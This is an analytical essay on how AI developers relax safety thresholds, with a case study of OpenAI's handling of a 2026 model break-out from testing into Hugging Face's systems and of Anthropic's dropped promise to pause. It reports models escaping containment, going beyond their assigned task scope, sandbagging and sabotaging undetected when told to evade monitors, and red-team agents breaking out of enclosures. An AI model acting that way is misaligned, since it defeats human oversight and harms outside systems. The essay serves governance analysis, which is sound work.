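# Revising safety thresholds after an incident: when relaxing a limit is legitimate

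## Safety thresholds in AI development and the ways they are relaxed

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it must do when they appear. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve developers that have issued one since September 2023 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents began as voluntary promises, but the European Union and California now attach legal duties to them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found it legally unclear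 what would count as a violation.

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments: if a model turns out to have a certain ability, the developer puts certain protections in place before going further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that can help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its developer would have to tighten security, control the release and monitor use in real time. These commitments are attractive, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), because they require difficult and costly precautions only for the models that need them.

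### How the parts of a framework connect

Suppose a developer is about to train a model called Heron. (Heron and its figures are invented.) The staff begin with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could cause serious harm. In theirs, a criminal gang with little technical skill uses a model to break into hospital networks and hold them to ransom. The staff ask what a model would need to be able to do for this to work, and use the answer to set a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. Their threshold is "the model can break into a well-defended network without human help".

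Nobody can check that sentence directly, so the staff pick a test. They build twenty simulated networks and count a model as having reached the threshold if it breaks into five or more. They also write down the required safeguards, which must be in place before a model past the threshold may be sold or, for the worst abilities, before its training may continue. Heron will need a filter that stops 99 out of 100 attack requests from hired testers, identity checks on customers, and defences against theft of the model. Last, they name the chief executive as the decision-maker, with a committee of safety staff to advise.

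Heron gets into seven networks. The release waits while engineers build the safeguards and testers attack them. The staff then assemble a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The chief executive must either accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, or refuse the release.

Published frameworks have the same parts, but these are less closely connected, especially the threat model and the threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how to connect them in principle. A developer would decide how likely and how severe a harm is tolerable, model the routes from a capability to that harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed the tolerable level. American aviation has a figure for tolerable risk, which limits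 the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly have nothing comparable. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining a tolerable level of risk in terms that outsiders could verify. A threshold without such a figure is hard to defend or challenge because nobody has said how much harm it was supposed to prevent.

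Testing and decision-making also leave room to relax a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, automated tests have cut-offs set in advance, but determining whether a model has crossed a threshold also involves "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

### Five kinds of relaxation

A relaxation is any change that permits what the earlier rule forbade. It can happen in five ways, and Heron's developer could use any of them to release the same model sooner.

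| Kind of relaxation | What Heron's developer does | Where the change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the threshold | Replaces "a well-defended network" with "a military network" | In the published threshold |
| Weakening the required safeguards | Asks the filter to stop 90 attack requests in 100 instead of 99 | In a safeguards standard, often an internal one |
| Changing how it measures the threshold | Allows Heron one attempt at each network instead of ten, after which it gets into four | In a test report |
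| Granting a waiver | Sells Heron for three months while the identity checks are unfinished | In the record of a decision |
| Lifting a halt | Resumes training that it had stopped after a break-in | In an announcement, if there is one |

Anyone with an old copy of the framework can detect a raised threshold by comparing the old wording with the new, but the other four changes in the table leave the threshold's wording unchanged.

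Heron's framework may still promise that its safeguards give "strong protection against misuse", while only the engineers know that the filter now has to stop nine requests in ten. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often commit to "developing" safeguards without specifying them in advance, so outsiders have nothing to compare later safeguards against.

A developer can relax a threshold even less visibly by changing how it tests a model. Test results depend partly on how many attempts testers allow, what software tools they supply, and whether they have switched off the model's trained refusals. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because techniques for drawing out its abilities keep improving. A developer can therefore choose weaker test settings and bring a model back under the threshold without changing the policy. Anterola, Ball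 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it difficult for third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Waivers and lifted halts can leave the text of a safety policy unchanged, since they are decisions about how to apply it. A waiver is permission to proceed once, or for a limited time, without meeting a rule that stays in force. One waiver may do little damage, but a long run of them can produce normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard because none has yet ended in disaster. Loose wording can make a waiver unnecessary. A developer that has promised only that it "may consider" a pause, or will pause "as appropriate" (both phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in use), can carry on without breaking any rule.

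Even when a developer changes its published text, readers who rely on its own explanation miss many of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and compared the changes with any account the developer had given. For the eight revisions that came with an account, a reader of the account could not have identified 64 per cent of the 392 material changes. The accounts did not mention 30 per cent of the material changes at all, and for the rest of the 64 per cent they named the general topic without saying what had changed or in which direction. Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them into another document. Readers could not have identified 70 per cent of weakenings from the accounts, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

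The 30 per cent figure is the more reliable one. Zhu was the only human coder and used language models as a check. The models disagreed with Zhu's coding fairly often about what counted as a hint, but much less about what had gone unmentioned. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. One of the edits shows that a threshold can also be loosened by removing its number. Google DeepMind had defined a level of AI-driven research as substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. The later version has only "historical rates", though the announcement of the revision described the levels as "sharpened".

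### Why developers set limits in advance, and why the limits cannot stay fixed

When a model reaches a threshold, its developer is poorly placed to decide how much danger is acceptable. By then it has paid for the training and may have promised customers a release date, and a competitor may be about to release something similar. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable "in hindsight", and that choosing a criterion beforehand guards against this motivated reasoning. Competition makes the problem worse, because when one laboratory weakens its standards, others have a market incentive to follow, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Setting a limit early also lets outsiders measure how far the developer later departs from it.

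A former researcher at a leading AI company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A red line is a fixed limit that, when crossed, triggers a large response from developers or governments. The description seems right on both counts, because a fixed limit doesn't adjust to circumstances and so can't be swayed by argument.

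Fixing the limit, though, only moves the incentive. If the threshold cannot change, the easiest thing to adjust is whatever the developer compares with it. Koessler and colleagues concede that limits on estimated risk give companies more reason to produce low estimates. If Heron's developer could not change its cut-off of five networks, it would start looking for a more lenient test.

There is also a good reason to let limits change, which is that their authors were guessing. Aviation and nuclear power learned much of their safety practice from accidents. AI developers have to write rules for abilities that no model has yet shown, and some of the possible harms are too large or too irreversible to learn from afterwards. Anterola and colleagues tried to put thresholds on a firmer footing by estimating the harm behind them. For each route of attack, the expected harm in a year is

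*attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

and the harm due to AI is the difference between this product with AI and without it, added up over all the routes. They then scale the result by how the developer releases the model, since a model that anyone can download and modify exposes the world to more than one behind identity checks. The arithmetic is simple and the inputs are poor. For worldwide damage from cybercrime they start from about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval running from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the success probabilities are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons they judged the evidence too thin to support any number.

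A threshold set by guesswork can be too strict as easily as too lax. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that developers were mostly asking whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that was. This can make thresholds too restrictive, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that the more concrete a red line is, the less accurately it may represent the danger it was meant to stand for.

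All twelve developers in METR's survey provide for updates to their safety policies. Magic, one of the smaller ones, says it may raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that more proficient models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Its board must approve such a change, with input from outside security and safety advisers. Some other developers reserve the right to lower their safeguards based on marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer's action adds to the risk others have already created.

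### What an incident changes

An incident usually gives evidence about some parts of a framework and not others. Suppose a customer gets past Heron's filter and into a company's network, but the developer's monitoring staff cut him off before he takes anything. This is a near miss, meaning that a protection failed but serious harm did not follow. The developer has learned that real attackers can beat its filter and that its monitoring caught this one, but almost nothing about whether five networks out of twenty was the right cut-off. If it now revises the cut-off and cites the incident, it is revising for some other reason.

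OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, and has a fast track for urgent risks. Google DeepMind, in a clause that METR reproduces, promises to update its framework more than once a year if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been materially undermined. Neither commitment specifies whether a revision should tighten or relax the requirements.

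An incident also raises the pressure to act, at first by stopping something. A developer may halt training or withdraw a model even when no written rule requires it. The halt then becomes expensive as customers wait and researchers sit idle. Somebody has to decide when it ends, possibly with no criterion, because nobody had planned it. An incident can therefore lead to a relaxation of the rules within weeks, even though one would expect it only to tighten them.

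### A sound limit and a sound process

A developer can arrive at the right limit through a flawed process. Suppose that, after Heron gets into seven networks, the developer raises the cut-off from five to eight because its engineers have found that the simulated networks lack alarms which real ones have, so the test overstated the danger. The engineers may well be right, and eight may be the better number. But they looked for faults in the test only because Heron had failed it. If Heron had got into three networks, nobody would have checked whether the test was too hard. A developer that examines its tests only after unwelcome results will correct the errors that overstate danger and miss those that understate it, even if each correction is honest.

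A developer can also follow a good process and still set a bad limit. It might bring in independent reviewers, record their dissent and publish its reasons in full, but rely on a threat model that left out a kind of attacker none of the reviewers thought of.

Outsiders rarely have the test results they would need to judge the limit itself, so they judge the process instead, though they often cannot see much of it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind and found commitments that had become vaguer or weaker. They acknowledged that the developers might have made some of these changes because they learned that the original commitments were poorly calibrated. They concluded that outsiders have difficulty telling adaptation from weakening without a log of the changes and the reasons for them. For Heron, such a log would have to show when the engineers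 first reported the missing alarms and whether the chief executive already had Heron's score by then.

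## OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, July to November 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human guidance, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. In version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" if a model reached Critical, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

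OpenAI had no standard for Critical when it wrote this. For High, the framework has an appendix with examples of safeguards, ways to test each one, and a list of required security practices. For Critical, it has little beyond the halt. OpenAI acknowledged the gap, writing that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In effect, the halt covered the case in which a model reached Critical before OpenAI had written the standard.

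The wording gave OpenAI considerable discretion. The company had to specify the safeguards, but it did not have to publish them or get outside agreement. It "expected" to update the framework, which is weaker than a promise. A separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm while a Critical model is in development, and OpenAI judges whether they do.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the report on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without it (the group has no power to "filibuster"). Changes to the framework go through the same process. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can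 reverse a decision.

### The break-in and the pauses that followed

In July 2026 several OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI, an unreleased research model about as large as the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this, and the company had reduced the safeguards for the test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitoring was running on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

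The framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. By that measure the break-in was a near miss. It gave OpenAI strong evidence that its containment could fail and that its monitoring had gaps, but much less evidence about where the Critical threshold should be or what a model past that threshold would need.

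OpenAI acted quickly at first. On 20 July it shut down a service that its training runs used, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day. By 29 July it was working with METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

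For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI later noted that it "did not halt all research". The exact dates are unclear, but on 18 August OpenAI described the pause as already over, so it seems to have begun by 4 August, before the company had reached any conclusion about a Critical model. If so, the halt clause cannot have caused the pause.

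A finding on 7 August triggered the clause. It concerned Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra had done so well in tests over the previous few days that the company could not rule out Critical ability. It introduced stricter security controls, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

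This was narrower than a halt to further development, because OpenAI continued work on Astra that met the new controls. It could be consistent with the rule in two ways. OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was Critical, so the halt may not yet have been required. Or OpenAI had already specified what a Critical model needs by writing the new controls, in which case the halt ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI did not say which explanation applied. It did comply with another passage of the framework, which requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical.

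On 18 August, OpenAI set out the new arrangements in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it had stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each run before letting it resume. It now required stronger isolation for any run that executed code written by a model, and tighter barriers between those runs and the internet. A significant number of Astra runs and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run had yet to meet the requirements. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework but gave no date.

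Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that teams would be unable to proceed until their runs met the requirements. On her account, a run could resume when it met a standard rather than after a fixed number of days. That is the right kind of condition, although outsiders had only a general description of the standard.

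It is also unclear which rule OpenAI was following. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had underscored their urgency. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, and that the framework committed the company to a pause. OpenAI itself said that day only that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

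On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model and declared the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The release came 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. Because OpenAI announced the designation and the finding of sufficient safeguards together, it never publicly held both that Astra was Critical and that the company had to stop.

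### The evidence for going ahead

OpenAI tested Astra hard, even though strong results could put it over the threshold. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. While working through them, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. OpenAI accepted the unwelcome result and based its case on the safeguards.

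The main evidence for those safeguards was a pair of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. A third comparison, released later in September by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, supports the opposite conclusion. The Next Web reported it on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
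|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks | Refusals of forbidden requests | 59% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI's imitation of the July evaluation, without active cyber safeguards | Attempts to break into surrounding systems | 56% | None |
| AISI's simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off | Completed attacks that nobody had requested, on targets outside the task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A jailbreak is a request worded to get round a model's trained refusals. Raising the score from 59 to 91.5 per cent cuts the share of jailbreaks that succeed from 41 to 8.5 per cent. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance, they would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and refusal is only the first layer of protection, followed by classifiers (automatic detectors that screen for abuse)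 and later investigation of suspicious accounts. The score therefore shows that one layer had improved a great deal against attacks OpenAI had collected, but not how often a determined attacker gets through all the layers. The post also gives no passing threshold for the score, although under the framework OpenAI is supposed to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard.

To simulate the July break-in, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been running when they broke out, and set up tempting targets in a simulated environment. A model could try to solve its task or go after the surrounding security infrastructure. The safeguards monitored the model but did not intervene, so the results reflect its own conduct. Sol went after the targets in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some tasks legitimately. A related test began just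 after an automatic reviewer had refused an agent permission for an action, and Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

The run of clean tests is decent evidence, though not proof, that Astra would not have done what the July models did in the same situation. It is weaker evidence about other situations because OpenAI, with the July incident in mind, had focused especially on keeping Astra within its assigned task.

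AISI's result appears to contradict OpenAI's, with Astra more than four times as likely as Sol to misbehave. The difference may partly be due to OpenAI counting attempts while AISI counted completed attacks. Sol may have started attacks about as often as Astra but been less able to finish them. AISI also tested a different scenario, a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people then install.

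Greater skill can't explain the whole result, though, because a model that never strayed outside its task would have scored zero however skilled it was. Whatever kept Astra's record clean in OpenAI's simulation of the July break-in did not carry over to a scenario that someone else designed. But AISI tested a pre-release version with the cyber classifiers off, so the 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often the released model would attack anyone. The experiment shows how the model behaved without one layer of protection. If a model's own restraint fails that often in some settings, the classifiers and monitoring have to stop more attacks.

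OpenAI had spent heavily on the monitoring. Before July it mainly monitored the runs it thought riskiest. From August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims for an alert to be raised within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

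OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the model use it monitors. Constantin called it "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, since the percentage applies only to monitored use and not to everything OpenAI runs. The figure measures effort, and a monitor can use a lot of computing and still miss things.

There was some reason to think it would. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Much of the monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

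OpenAI replied that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for which no such instruction is mentioned, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, though a model that is harder to monitor might draw fewer flags for that reason alone.

Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the break-in. This supports selling Astra to customers, who get those safeguards. It supports the decision to resume training less strongly, because in July the models were in the company's own research environment, where the safeguards were weaker.

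### Whether the halt rule worked

By 28 August OpenAI had published neither a Critical standard nor a revised framework. The nearest thing to a standard appeared on 1 September, in a passage of *Path to Astra* on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. OpenAI must keep malicious users from developing the worst attacks with the model, and it must be able to detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. The passage gives no measure of success for either aim. In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It seems not to have published a revised framework by December 2026, although it is hard to be certain.

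One can still reasonably argue that the rule worked as written. OpenAI had a valuable model close to release and announced that the model might be too dangerous under the company's own policy. It delayed research at what it called "great cost". The research that resumed did so under stricter controls, and OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. The clause required only that OpenAI specify what a Critical model needs, not that it halt work for long or bring in an outside judge. A defender could add that nobody could have written a good standard in April 2025. Some of the August 2026 controls address weaknesses that OpenAI discovered only in July, and a standard written the year before might have missed them.

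The objection is that OpenAI wrote the missing standard itself when it already had the model and was planning to release it, then found that it had met the standard. Setting a limit in advance is supposed to prevent this. The company had said it expected to do the work before any model reached the threshold, but it did the work in the 25 days after one probably had. The leadership that would make the decision had also appointed the members of the group advising on whether the safeguards were sufficient. There is no direct evidence that commercial pressure changed the decision, but the objection doesn't depend on such evidence, because the question would not have arisen if OpenAI had written the standard first.

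The wording makes matters worse because OpenAI used the same phrase, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, for High models and then, on 1 September, to clear a Critical one. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch had complained about version 2 that such safeguards would be necessary and sufficient at any level of danger, so the phrase is meaningless. The controls on Astra were certainly stricter than those on Sol, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much stricter they had to be.

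On balance, the favourable account is right that OpenAI slowed down and that its protections were better than in July. But the account can't establish that they improved enough, because OpenAI had never written down what would be enough. OpenAI lifted a halt on the strength of its safeguards, without invoking the framework's separate clause on what competitors have done. The same decision combined stricter controls in one place with permission to go ahead in another.

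### The September pause and the models that followed

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had said in August that its new network controls were designed so that one compromised run or service could not give access to the internet by itself. Either the design was flawed or the company had not applied it everywhere. OpenAI contained the incident, but the August requirements had failed at one of their main purposes, which was to keep every model in training off the internet.

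OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume only once it was confident additional safeguards were in place. Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

More is known about what OpenAI did during this pause than about what it did in August. It had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors in OpenAI's services, which they used to escape their enclosures, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to shut down runs. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security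 overhaul* (2026). A flat ban is easier to check than a requirement for "stronger" isolation, because a model in training either has a live connection or does not.

OpenAI's conclusion from the exercise was more guarded. It had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that take some effort, and it relies on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that they had not verified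 the fixes. By the time they reported, training had been running for three weeks.

There seems to be no published test that OpenAI had to pass for either restart. In August it said that runs had to meet new security requirements. In September it said that it had to be confident, and afterwards it described the work that had made it confident. The October account is better because it includes failures and a rule that others could in principle check, but it still describes a decision that had already been made.

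In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is probably the best single piece of evidence for the favourable reading of August, because OpenAI held back a model it wanted to sell while it still had no published Critical standard. But the test result also suggests that the good behaviour OpenAI had reported for Astra was fragile, since the company had praised the earlier version specifically for staying within scope.

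On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and rated it Critical as well. The company first gave it to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to approved security specialists over the following weeks. According to company figures reported by the broadcaster CNA, the model had helped OpenAI's researchers find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and build working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them new. OpenAI also said it had sent 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers with proposed repairs.

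The safety argument for such a product has to differ from the one for Astra. A high refusal rate is of little use in a tool that customers buy to build attacks, so the protection depends mostly on who the customers are. The framework allows OpenAI to argue for a release on the grounds that the people with access will not misuse it. It lists identity checks among the safeguards for this, and suggests testing them by widening access in steps while watching closely for abuse. However, vetting customers does not prevent a model from exceeding its instructions on its own, as happened in July.

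OpenAI had a more settled procedure by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The procedure divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees, and release, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, the company has to rely more on the model's own restraint and the controls around it. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Reviewers ask whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, describes a control room that can cut off the output of research runs within 35 seconds of an order to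 stop.

A safety case for training fills part of a gap in version 2, which covers release at length but has little on the work that comes before it. Both incidents began in that earlier work, the July one in an internal test and the September one in a training run. The safety case also requires someone to argue that a run is safe before it starts, whereas previously a run could continue until something went wrong.

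Reviewers have a less firm role in the new stages than under version 2, where the Safety Advisory Group assesses every release that the framework covers. OpenAI wrote that its determinations for the new stages "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee, which could mean every time or only when somebody thinks it necessary. OpenAI described the procedure in a post and did not change the framework. If no revision has appeared since, the official rule for a Critical model is still to halt development until OpenAI has specified a standard, and OpenAI has released two Critical models under that rule.

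## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and the argument from competitors

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, no longer had a general promise to halt. It had dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. The change came before that summer's break-ins, so it was not a response to them. The company's own incidents began only in April, and it did not disclose them until July. Anthropic relaxed the rule because of what competitors might do.

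### The promise before February 2026

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version of the policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, was still a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

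The required safeguards came in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If Anthropic's tests could not show that a new model fell well short of helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would treat the model as past the threshold and require the ASL-3 safeguards. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

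If the safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed too, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers or, where security was the problem, delete its weights. It also would not train anything equally capable in the meantime: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely, but the policy did require a halt and specified what would end it.

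The rule was less complete for more dangerous models, because Anthropic had not written the ASL-4 safeguards they would need. It promised to describe those safeguards before training or deploying any such model, which left much the same gap as OpenAI's missing standard for Critical.

A footnote also allowed an exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate. The old promise was therefore not quite as firm as its opening lines suggested, and the argument from competitors predated 2026.

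### What version 3.0 changed

The 2026 rewrite made that exception the basis of the whole policy. Anthropic now has two lists of protections, one for what it plans to do regardless of other companies and one for what the whole industry should do. The second list contains the most demanding requirements, and Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

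The two lists differ a good deal for models that could help expert teams develop new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the threat. This plan may satisfy the recommendation, but Anthropic does not promise that it will, or promise to hold the model back if it doesn't.

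A promise to delay survives in an appendix. It covers only "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and it applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead.
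- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave such a race as its reason for rewriting the policy, and a promise to delay would disadvantage it most there. Anthropic also warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether either situation applied, and would have to use its best judgement.

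In exchange, the company took on new duties to explain itself. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that covers the dangers of its models, the protections in place and why it believes the benefits justify the risk. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic has met some of these goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, nearly three months before the target date. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but it is some evidence that a public goal can produce work even without a promise to pause if the goal is missed.

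Version 3.0 also has a special procedure for decisions that rely on what competitors are doing. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must report how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but in this case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both explicitly approve the report. Oddly, this makes the argument from competitors harder to use for a single model than it was for rewriting the whole policy, because policy changes need the board's approval but only consultation with the trust.

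### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic presented the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but everyone ends up worse off. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence what happened next. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

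Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the new policy added three more practical reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, RAND, an American research institute, has described a security standard against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

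The third of these is true, but it does not by itself support Anthropic's conclusion. Under the old policy, a company that could not build adequate safeguards was supposed to stop, however difficult they were to build. To justify going ahead without safeguards that it cannot build alone, a company must also show that stopping alone would do no good. Anthropic's case therefore depends mostly on the argument from competitors.

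The ambiguity had not forced Anthropic to change the rule either. In unclear cases, the company had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it reported that it had implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs". The old rule had worked at the levels where Anthropic had tried it, but the company was worried about later levels.

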